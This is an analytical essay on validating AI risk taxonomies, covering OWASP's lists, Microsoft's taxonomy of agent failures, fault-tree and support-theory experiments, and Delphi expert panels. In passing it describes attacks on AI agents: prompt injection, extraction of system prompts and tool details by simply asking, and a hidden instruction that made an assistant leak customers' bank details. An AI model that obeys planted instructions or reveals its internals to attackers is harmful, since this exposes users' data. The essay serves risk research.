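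This is a smaller problem in the setting for which Lawshe designed the ratio. Before judges assess a test for electricians, somebody can watch electricians at work and list their tasks, and the judges can compare the test with that list. AI risks have no equivalent job to observe from start to finish. The nearest substitute is a list of risks from people who have not seen the taxonomy. If $L$ is the set of different risks that practitioners name in answer to an open question, and $A$ is again what the named categories cover, the designer can report

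$$\frac{|L \cap A|}{|L|}$$

along with every risk that did not fit. Unlike Lawshe's ratio, this figure falls when the designer deletes a category that people need. It still misses whatever none of the practitioners thought to name.

### How OWASP chose its lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, consults practitioners on a much larger scale to produce two ranked lists of AI security risks. The first covers applications built on large language models. Steve Wilson, who founded that list, recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* that it began in spring 2023 with a draft by ChatGPT. Wilson had used ChatGPT to summarise research papers he had collected, then gave it examples from OWASP's older list for web applications and asked for a top ten in a similar format.

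OWASP says nearly 500 experts worked on its list, more than 125 of them actively. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds until ten remained. Smaller teams then revised the entries and opened them to public review. Unlike the developers in the fault studies, these contributors could propose categories before the list was final.

Later votes left less room for new ideas. For the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) put 34 candidates to a vote in June 2024 and had reduced them to 12 by October. It then asked each voter to choose ten, which in effect meant picking two to drop.

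How the organisers merged candidates mattered at least as much as the vote. Two of the 34 candidates concerned leaks of the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. In July, the editor of the project's newsletter suggested spreading these leaks across three existing entries, which would have left them without a category of their own (OWASP, 2024). They instead got their own entry, which the 2026 edition broadened and renamed "hidden context exposure".

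For the 2026 edition, the organisers compared the vote with incident records for the first time. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that they collected 7,714 records, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The vote determined three-quarters of each entry's score and the incidents one-quarter, because the organisers did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh practitioners' judgment.

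The practitioner vote and the incident data disagreed sharply in places. Practitioners ranked prompt injection, the use of hidden or misleading instructions to control a model, first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Misinformation, meaning plausible but wrong output, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incidents. OWASP explains the gap for prompt injection by saying that companies defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the same argument could be made for any popular entry that the data contradict, so it needs a test, such as whether companies with weaker defences suffer more of these attacks.

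The vote is evidence of which risks practitioners consider most urgent. That suits a top ten, which is meant to list priorities rather than every risk. Companies that use it as a full checklist are assuming it is complete, which the voters didn't decide.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compared the breadth of OWASP's coverage with that of Cisco's rival framework. On seven dimensions, they gave OWASP one "yes", three "partial" and three "no", and gave Cisco seven out of seven. Several of the dimensions, including coverage of the whole life cycle and of images and audio as well as text, were also among the principles they had used to design Cisco's framework, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed.

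### Microsoft's taxonomy after a year of attacks

Microsoft interviewed outside practitioners about its taxonomy of failures in AI agents after many people inside the company had already approved it. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) reports that the company's red team catalogued failures from its own attacks on Microsoft's agents, and that colleagues in research, security and product groups vetted the result. The team then interviewed outside practitioners who were developing agents, to "polish the taxonomy further".

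Fourteen months later, after a year of attacks on agents in real use, the team added seven categories. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the attacks confirmed some earlier predictions, disproved others and revealed failures the team had not anticipated.

The seven additions partly reflect changes in the technology, not just failures of the interviews. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, appeared only in January 2026, and a security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Interviewees in early 2025 could not have described attacks on it. Another addition, "goal hijacking", mainly separates out something that the old category of "agent compromise" had covered too loosely.

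"Capability disclosure" is harder to explain by the passage of time. It covers an agent revealing its internal design, such as the names of its tools, the structure of its system prompt or the rules for when it must ask a human for approval. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the attackers often got just by asking. OWASP's contributors had already proposed system prompt leakage in 2024, so a comparison with that project's candidates would have suggested at least part of the category.

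Experience with older systems may have misled practitioners here. Microsoft notes that a leaked prompt is mostly an embarrassment in a chatbot, but in an agent it shows the attacker what to attack next. Those who judged the first version by the problems that had mattered in chatbots could reasonably have found nothing missing.

### Who answers, and who is never asked

Practitioners may find a taxonomy familiar because of how they were recruited. For the survey about MCP servers, the researchers invited about 1,200 maintainers and recent contributors, all from projects in their dataset. None had helped build the taxonomy, which the researchers cite as evidence of independence. But the researchers had built it from discussions in projects like these, so some respondents were probably judging a summary of faults they had reported themselves. Shah and colleagues also wrote to leading contributors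 to the projects they had studied, although they recruited more widely through online forums.

People who answer a survey may differ from people who don't. Only 4.6% of those invited to the MCP server survey replied, and a maintainer who found the taxonomy useless had little reason to reply. The direction of the bias isn't always obvious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry more than their peers.

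Reviewers may also have ties to each other's work. OWASP released its list for agents in December 2025 and says that more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists Peter Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft's red team as members of its expert review board. Bryan led Microsoft's taxonomy and Jones contributed to it, and that taxonomy refers to an earlier OWASP document on threats to agents. Any agreement between the two lists is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

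Some reviewers also have a commercial interest. OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list included praise from project sponsors and supporters, several of which sell AI security products (OWASP, 2026). These companies' knowledge is valuable because they see many attacks, but they have less reason to promote a risk that no product addresses.

Reviewers' politeness is harder to measure. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite a national cybersecurity agency's reply as a sign that reviewers received the list for agents well. The agency thanked them for the chance to review "another phenomenal document" and called it very clear. A reviewer who had found missing categories might have begun with the same praise. Designers can make criticism easier by having somebody else conduct the interviews, or by paying for each real case that fits no category, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws.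 They can also include a made-up category. If most participants call it relevant, their approval of the other categories is weak evidence.

These remedies all leave out people who were never invited to take part. Shah and colleagues divide agent faults into reasoning and control, context and memory, tools and integration, and infrastructure. This suits developers, who have to repair the software. La Malfa and colleagues started with an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, looked for workplace scenarios that did not fit it, and extended it to 15 categories and 44 subcategories. The extended taxonomy has separate groups for human, organisational and societal risks, as well as faults in the agent's own actions.

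After the leak of bank details, the engineers could explain how the hidden instruction got past the assistant, and the employees could say whether they still checked its replies before it sent them. Only the customers know how the leak affected them. They may have had an account frozen, missed a rent payment, or spent weeks on the phone proving that they had not made a transfer. If the company interviews only engineers, it may record these harms only as "privacy".

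## Experiments on whether people notice a missing category

Practitioners may fail to report even a risk they know well if the list they are given leaves it out. Psychologists have studied this failure since the 1970s, mostly with lists unrelated to AI. They usually remove part of a list and measure how much people's answers change.

### The car that would not start

The best-known experiment is in Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. The experiment used one that showed why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

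The same three psychologists give the procedure and the numbers in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch of the diagram had caused. The full diagram was shown to 93 students, while 29 saw it without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 26 saw it without those for the battery, fuel system and other engine problems. The instructions told everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which is more warning than a reviewer gets when simply asked whether a taxonomy is complete.

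If a diagram of why cars fail omits a branch, the failures that branch covered belong under "all other problems". Students who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%.

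The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full diagram, and 16 saw it without the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief. The table compares the share each group gave "other" with two benchmarks. The lower benchmark is the share "other" would get if people forgot the deleted branches entirely and scaled up everything else to reach 100%. The upper benchmark is the share it would get if they allowed for the deleted branches in full.

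| Group with a shortened diagram | "Other" if they forgot the deleted branches | "Other" as they judged it | "Other" if they allowed for them fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students (no battery, fuel system or other engine problems) | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

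The first group of students made their estimates almost exactly as if the deleted branches did not exist. Scaling up the full-diagram estimates would give 43.2% for the battery and 31.6% for the fuel system, and the students estimated 43.2% and 30.9%.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, which seems too harsh. The mechanics went about a third of the way from the lower benchmark to the upper one, while students with the same diagram went 4% of the way. But the groups of mechanics were small, and they still did not do well, giving "other" less than mechanics with the full diagram had given to the ignition system alone.

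These comparisons don't require knowing how often batteries fail. If the groups were similar to begin with, their answers should have agreed on average, and they didn't. The experiment tests less directly whether people noticed the gap, because a student could have noticed that mischief was missing and thought it too rare to matter. That can't explain the answers of the second group, whose diagram lacked the battery. Students with the full diagram considered battery failure the most common cause, at 26.4%, which is more than the second group gave to all unlisted causes combined.

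A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened diagram judged it less likely overall that a car would fail to start. If the same is true of AI, an incomplete taxonomy could hide particular risks and also make a system look safer overall.

Presenting one branch as two also made people attribute about 30% more failures to the same set of problems, while adding detail within a branch had little effect. A taxonomy with five security categories and one for harm to workers may therefore lead readers to overestimate security risks, even if every category belongs in it.

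### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around results like these. According to Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description $A$ has some amount of support, $s(A)$, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

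$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

The important assumption concerns what happens when somebody "unpacks" a description by spelling out the possibilities it contains. If $B$ consists of $B_1, \dots, B_k$, then

$$s(B) \le s(B_1) + \dots + s(B_k)$$

Suppose a manager asks an employee whether the email assistant's next incident will be misuse or something else. The employee gives misuse a support of 6 and "something else" a support of 4, so the judged probability of misuse is $6/10$, or 60%. The manager then breaks "something else" into bias, privacy, unreliable output and anything remaining. The employee gives these support of 3, 2, 3 and 1, a total of 9. Support for misuse is still 6, so its judged probability falls to $6/15$, or 40%. The employee now judges misuse less likely than the alternatives combined, despite learning nothing new about the assistant.

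Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* by asking 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that added appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

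Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%, while doctors with the long list gave the same set of possibilities a total of 69%. Leaving appendicitis and two other diagnoses off the list also nearly doubled the probability of gastroenteritis, from 16% to 31%. The doctors still did far better than the students with the car diagram, perhaps because appendicitis is such an obvious explanation for this pain that many of them remembered it unprompted.

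Judging possibilities one at a time caused a related error. The researchers told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack, and asked each to estimate the probability of only one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. The four average estimates should have totalled 100%, but came to 164%. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, explain that people who judge a single possibility lump all the alternatives into one "residual", which makes those alternatives seem less well supported. An expert who rates the likelihood of "misuse" on its own may lump all other AI risks together in the same way.

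Lists can change decisions as well. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a head CT scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the case description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% said yes. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, such as bleeding around the brain, 32% did. Both versions said many diagnoses were possible.

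Some of support theory's details are probably wrong. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. This held for another medical scenario, where one group of students put a patient's chance of surviving a hospital stay at 78% and another put the chance of dying at 21%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found some pairs that added up to more than 100% and others to less. Their results challenge the theory's formula more than the basic observation that people underrate what a list doesn't mention.

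### Why people underrate what is missing

Researchers disagree about why this happens, and the explanation affects what a taxonomy's designer should do. People may simply not think of the missing causes. They may think of them but assign them to a remaining branch, for example by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram would have included anything important.

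Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. They varied how credible the diagram's cover story was, and observed which causes people could think of and how they categorised them. People commonly failed to think of causes, and ambiguous categories made the problem worse wherever a designer could not remove the ambiguity. Trust in the diagram explained none of the error, although people had clear expectations of what a credible diagram should contain.

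The result on trust may not carry over to AI taxonomies. A list from NIST or Microsoft has much more authority than a diagram of car faults in a psychology experiment. A junior engineer who can't find a risk on such a list may decide that someone else is responsible for it.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, offer an explanation that does not depend on memory. They suggest that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Each category would start at about 14% on a diagram with seven branches and at 25% on one with four. Part of the increase in "other" on the shortened car diagrams could therefore come from having fewer branches. If so, even the mechanics may have remembered less than their answers suggest.

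Expertise seems to help. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although they also failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. In another of the experiments, people who had to list more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to list fewer. Listing many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. In further experiments, it was mainly people with less knowledge who reacted this way, while those with more knowledge relied on the reasons they had recalled.

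Reviewing a taxonomy by asking each participant for ten missing risks can mislead participants about how complete it is. Someone who struggles to name more than four may conclude that the list is nearly complete, when the struggle shows only that thinking of risks is hard.

### Repetition and belief

Familiarity might also make people approve of a list. In 1977, Lynn Hasher and colleagues had students rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The ratings rose for statements repeated in every session, whether they were true or false, but not for statements that appeared only once.

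Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition made people more inclined to believe even statements that contradicted what they knew. For example, people who could correctly name the kilt still found the statement that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots more believable if they had seen it before.

These experiments bear only indirectly on lists of risks, because they tested single statements, many of them trivia, and participants did not judge whether a list was complete. Still, a practitioner who has read ten frameworks built around bias, privacy and misuse may find an eleventh convincing partly because it repeats the same categories. Repetition could even help reviewers, since somebody who has seen "privacy" on ten lists should easily notice when the eleventh omits it. But it would not help them notice a category that all ten lists had missed.

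### What professionals leave out of their own lists

People who write a list from scratch also leave things out. In a 2006 study of three British construction projects, Gregory Carter and Simon Smith compared the hazards identified in the projects' written work plans with those the plans should have identified, given current knowledge. The plans identified 89.9% of the hazards on a nuclear industry project, and 72.8% and 66.5% on the other two. On each project, at most 6.7% of the plans identified every hazard.

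AI has no comparably full list of known dangers, so the same test on AI risks would probably flatter the people who are tested.

Slovic and colleagues collected examples of what experts in several fields had overlooked. Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for separate safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Other experts overlooked human error, harm that builds up slowly and how people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees, for example, encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly flood losses rose.

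The psychologists chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often experts overlook a danger. But they show that experts can know every part of a system and still miss how the parts interact. The same could easily happen with the email assistant if one team reviews its access to customer records and another reviews its ability to send messages.

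### How to design an approval study

Taxonomy designers can borrow the psychologists' method by asking reviewers to list the risks they can think of before seeing the taxonomy. The designers set no quota, since a quota could make less knowledgeable reviewers overconfident. They can then prompt reviewers with the kinds of danger that experts in other fields have missed: what could build up slowly, what could defeat several safeguards at once, and how people might behave differently once they feel safe.

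Next, the designer randomly assigns each reviewer to see either the full taxonomy or a version with a category known to matter removed. The designer asks all the reviewers whether anything is missing and, if so, what. The share who name the deleted category shows how good similar reviewers are at noticing a gap.

This figure gives approval of the full taxonomy a meaning it otherwise lacks. Let $d$ be the share of reviewers who report a gap when there is one, and $f$ the share who report a gap when there isn't. When a reviewer reports nothing missing, the odds that the taxonomy has a gap change by a factor of

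$$\frac{1 - d}{1 - f}$$

Suppose the designer initially puts the probability of a gap at 50%, and $f$ is 5%. If only 20% of reviewers notice a deleted category, the factor is $0.80/0.95$, or 0.84, and one reviewer's approval lowers the probability of a gap to 46%. If 90% notice, the factor is about 0.11, and the same approval lowers the probability to 10%. Every volunteer in the EvoRiskBench study agreed that its nine entry points gave good coverage, but no group saw only eight, so we can't tell which of these two cases their approval is closer to.

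The calculation optimistically assumes that a real gap is as easy to notice as the deleted category. Designers can delete only categories they already know about, and reviewers have probably seen many of those on other lists. Even if most reviewers notice that "privacy" is missing, they may not notice the absence of a risk that nobody has named yet. Designers should therefore delete obscure categories as well as familiar ones, using a separate group of reviewers for each.

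Broad categories complicate the result, as they did for the car diagrams. If the company deletes "privacy", a reviewer may report no gap because "misuse" seems to cover leaks. To check whether reviewers simply overlooked the gap, the designer can afterwards ask them to classify a few specific cases, including one from the deleted category, with "none of these" as an option. A reviewer who files the leak of bank details under "misuse" has found a place for it, although that category may not help anyone prevent similar leaks. A reviewer who reported no gap but then answers "none of these" had overlooked the missing category.

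The first version of the MIT repository had no category for multi-agent risks, so researchers could use it to test whether people notice a missing category. They could show the old list to one group of practitioners and the new list to another, then count how many in the first group ask about harms that arise when AI systems interact. Participants would need to be people who have not read the current version, and they will be harder to find as the repository becomes more widely used.

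## Delphi panels

In a Delphi panel, the organisers question experts in several rounds, show them the group's anonymous answers between rounds and let them revise their own. The experts can therefore learn, without meeting, from gaps that others have noticed, which they couldn't do if each filled in a questionnaire alone. A panel can write a taxonomy, correct an existing one, or only rate the entries on a list that the organisers supply. Publishers may describe any of these as expert consensus, but a panel that only rates entries has not checked whether the list is complete.

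### How a panel works

Researchers at RAND, a non-profit institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. In an early exercise (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), seven experts took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs would reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and nobody could check them. Panels still usually answer questions that cannot be checked. According to Khodyakov (2023), people often use expert consensus as a substitute for empirical evidence that does not exist.

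If the company with the email assistant ran a traditional panel, it would go roughly like this:

1. The organisers ask each expert separately what could go wrong with the assistant, then merge the answers into a list.
2. Each expert rates every risk on the list and can give reasons. The organisers calculate the median rating and the spread.
3. Each expert sees the group's ratings and the unsigned reasons, then keeps or changes their own rating.
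4. The organisers repeat the third step until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. They report the group's opinion as a statistic, such as the final median.

Many modern panels skip the open question and start from a finished list. This saves time, but it removes the step where experts can most easily name a risk the organisers overlooked.

Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, gives three basic features of the method: the organisers do not say who gave which answer, control the feedback, and express the group's opinion as a statistic. Anonymity matters because experts in a meeting respond to each other's rank and confidence as well as to the arguments. A junior engineer may not want to contradict the head of security, who may defend a bad estimate because colleagues have already heard it. Anonymity lets the engineer disagree safely and the head of security back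 down without embarrassment.

Anonymity has drawbacks too. Nobody has to defend a careless rating, and experts can't question each other directly. It also doesn't remove the pressure to agree with the majority, since everyone can still see what the majority thinks.

### Agreement and accuracy

In most of RAND's experiments, Dalkey found that opinions varied widely in the first round but converged strongly, moving closer together in each later round. But a group can converge on a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

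Suppose five experts estimate how many of the assistant's next 10,000 emails will go to the wrong person. They answer 10, 15, 30, 40 and 55, so the median and the mean are both 30. The true number is 10. The table shows three ways the experts might respond after seeing the median, assuming that those who change their answers move halfway towards it.

| Who moves | Second-round answers | Gap between highest and lowest | Mean |
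|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (first round) | 10, 15, 30, 40, 55 | 45 | 30 |
| Everyone | 20, 22.5, 30, 35, 42.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Only the two highest | 10, 15, 30, 35, 42.5 | 32.5 | 26.5 |
| Only the two lowest | 20, 22.5, 30, 40, 55 | 35 | 33.5 |

The experts agree more closely in all three cases, but the mean becomes more accurate only when the two experts with the highest estimates revise them. Agreement is strongest when everyone revises, but the mean doesn't become more accurate. A Delphi panel therefore improves accuracy only if the least knowledgeable experts revise their estimates the most.

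RAND published one of the harshest criticisms of Delphi, its own method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) compared Delphi with the scientific standards of the time for designing tests, choosing samples, using experts and interpreting results. Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice", and that researchers should replace it with rigorous questionnaires and experiments, except perhaps as an informal aid to thinking. A book, *Delphi Critique*, followed in 1975. Peter Goldschmidt replied the same year that many Delphi studies were indeed poor, but that critics should not confuse bad applications with the method itself. This defence is fair, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a particular panel.

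In 1991, Fred Woudenberg reviewed the quantitative studies, with more experiments to draw on than earlier reviewers had. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments, or that panels reached consensus by spreading information. Panelists seemed to change their answers mainly because they felt pressure to conform when they saw the group's statistics.

Gene Rowe and George Wright gave a more favourable assessment of Delphi in 1999, based on a count of studies comparing Delphi groups with other groups. Delphi groups did better than groups whose members answered separately and had their answers averaged in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

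These reviews conflict less than they seem to. Counting how often Delphi did better doesn't show how much better it did, and Rowe and Wright agreed with Woudenberg that Delphi had not proved better than other structured methods. They also pointed out that the typical laboratory version differed from the original method, for example in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they received, so a well-run panel might do better. An experiment they published in 1996 supports this. The panellists whose first answers were most accurate changed them least, as the method requires. Panellists who saw other people's reasons were less inclined to change their answers than those who saw only statistics, but their changes tended to improve accuracy.

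The evidence suggests that Delphi usually improves somewhat on a simple average, and that panels should exchange reasons as well as numbers. But most of this evidence comes from questions whose numerical answers the researchers could look up, so it shows little about whether panels notice missing categories. Still, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) report in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* that many fields now use the method and that medicine in particular treats it as a gold standard for gathering expert opinion.

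### The 2026 study of 272 AI experts

In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study that asked experts which AI risks are most serious, who is most vulnerable to each, and who is responsible for dealing with it. They published the study in 2026 and summarise it in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through invitations to people in a database, nominations by participants, a public form and professional networks. They could track responses only for the invitations and nominations, and 163 of the 826 people approached in those ways (20%) completed the survey. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. About 79% came from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. Nine said they worked at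 a frontier AI company.

Experts declared which of the 24 risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. This should have kept out some uninformed guesses, but the entry requirements concerned AI risk in general, so nobody had to prove their knowledge of a particular risk. The 272 experts made 2,296 declarations of expertise, an average of more than eight risks each. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so no severity estimate represents the views of the whole panel.

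The Delphi panel had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the first, experts gave ratings and could explain them. In later rounds, they could revise their answers after seeing charts of the group's ratings, unsigned comments and summaries of the comments. Some of the summaries were AI-generated. In all, 214 experts (79%) completed every round.

The researchers pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time. This probably helped keep people in the study, but it made unchanged answers ambiguous, because an expert might have kept a rating after reading twelve comments or might have just clicked past it.

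### How the experts rated severity

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, publishes the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
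| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

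If $p_k$ is the share of points an expert gives to level $k$, the expected severity is

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

An expert who gives 20 points to "substantial", 60 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic" therefore gives the risk an expected severity of 4.

The experts did this under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for six of the risks. The researchers reported some of the business-as-usual figures as reductions, so those figures are approximate.

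| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | about 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | about 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| False information | 13% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe above 10%. With pragmatic mitigations, five did: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

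These numbers are easy to misread because an outcome could be rated catastrophic without killing anyone. Experts had to use the highest level that applied to any kind of harm, so fraud that cost $100 billion over five years would count as catastrophic. That is $20 billion a year, and some panellists wrote that fraud and cyberattacks involving AI already cost more. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm that "could kill millions". However, some of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks may come from experts who were thinking of financial losses.

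The financial scale also has a gap. Six people who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophe, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. They did not raise the top of the "severe" level, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They acknowledge the gap and explain that a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer.

The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity because they thought the usual thresholds did not suit answers that spread points over several levels. That was sensible, but it means the averages do not show agreement. If three of 34 experts are certain of catastrophe and the other 31 give it a probability of 3.5%, the average is 12%, although no expert's estimate is close to that. The study's experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

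The effect of the mitigations is also uncertain. The researchers deliberately kept the scenario vague, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, which is a narrow range for problems as different as fraud and environmental harm. One panellist wondered whether people were subtracting a round number, which the results can't rule out.

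### What counted as consensus

For vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers did define consensus. Experts used a five-point scale, from "not at all vulnerable" to "extremely vulnerable" or from "not at all responsible" to "primarily responsible". If $x$ is a rating and $m$ the group's median, there was consensus when

$$\text{share}(|x - m| \le 1) \ge 90\% \quad \text{and} \quad \text{share}(x = m) > 60\%$$

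Suppose 100 experts rate how vulnerable the company's customers are to a leak of their bank details. In each of these invented panels the median is 4, "highly vulnerable":

| Panel | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 | Within one point | On the median | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 15 | 65 | 15 | 95% | 65% | Yes |
| B | 0 | 5 | 20 | 55 | 20 | 95% | 55% | No |
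| C | 0 | 15 | 10 | 65 | 10 | 85% | 65% | No |

Panel B fails because too few experts chose the median, and Panel C because too many were more than one point away from it. The study states its consensus rule inconsistently. The share of experts who must choose the median is more than 60% in the methods section but more than 50% in the supplementary material, and the chart captions give only the 90% condition. Panel B would have reached consensus under either of the looser versions.

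The experts agreed most at the top of the vulnerability scale. Each item they rated paired one kind of organisation or person with one risk. They reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers conclude that experts agree about who is highly vulnerable and are less certain about the middle of the scale.

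That may be true, but the scale would produce much of this pattern by itself. For the median to be 5, more than half of the experts must have chosen 5, which satisfies the 50% version of the second condition and comes close to satisfying the 60% version. A median of 3 doesn't require that much agreement. If 45 experts choose 2, 10 choose 3 and 45 choose 4, the median is 3 even though only a tenth of the panel chose it.

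The top of the scale can also hide disagreement. Suppose experts' private opinions form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and each expert picks the nearest available rating. If the curve is centred on 3, about 94% choose 2, 3 or 4, but only 47% choose 3, so there is no consensus. If it is centred on 5, everyone who would have gone higher has to choose 5. About 73% then choose 5 and 97% choose 4 or 5, which is a clear consensus even though the experts' opinions differ just as much as before.

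The top of the scale can't account for all of the agreement, because the experts also often reached consensus that companies providing computing power and data were only "minimally vulnerable", a rating of 2. Still, the gap between 81% and 14% is poor evidence that experts know more about extreme cases. Researchers could test this by giving a new panel a scale with more ratings at the top and checking whether its members still agree on the cases that were rated 5.

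The final ratings also can't show how the experts came to agree. If most of them had already chosen "extremely vulnerable" in September, their agreement didn't depend on the feedback, but if they switched to it in October after seeing the chart, Woudenberg's explanation, pressure to conform, is possible. The comments show that at least some experts had reasons for changing their ratings. One raised several ratings for schools and universities after reading other panellists' arguments, and explained how AI tutors and grading systems could leak pupils' records or repeat each other's mistakes.

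### What the panel could not change

The researchers gave the panel 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, with a definition of each. They chose this taxonomy because it was the most comprehensive synthesis available at the time, and because they wanted to be confident that it covered the full range of risks without overlap. They relied on the people who had built the taxonomy for that confidence, and no survey question tested whether it did. Experts who thought a risk was missing could mention it in a comment but could not add it to the list for others to rate.

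Some panellists used their comments to criticise the categories anyway. One argued that a lack of transparency was not a harm in itself, and that other categories already covered its consequences. Another described multi-agent risks, the repository's newest category, as more of a catalyst for other risks than a separate risk. A third asked for a new type of affected person to cover anyone refused a loan or a job by a company that uses AI. The survey's "affected stakeholder" was probably meant to include such people, but the expert evidently read the term more narrowly.

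This panel could not revise its list. If it could, the organisers would have put these proposals to the other experts in the next round. An expert who thought transparency did not belong on the list could express that only by giving it a low severity rating, which looked the same as a rating from an expert who thought the category was valid but the danger small.

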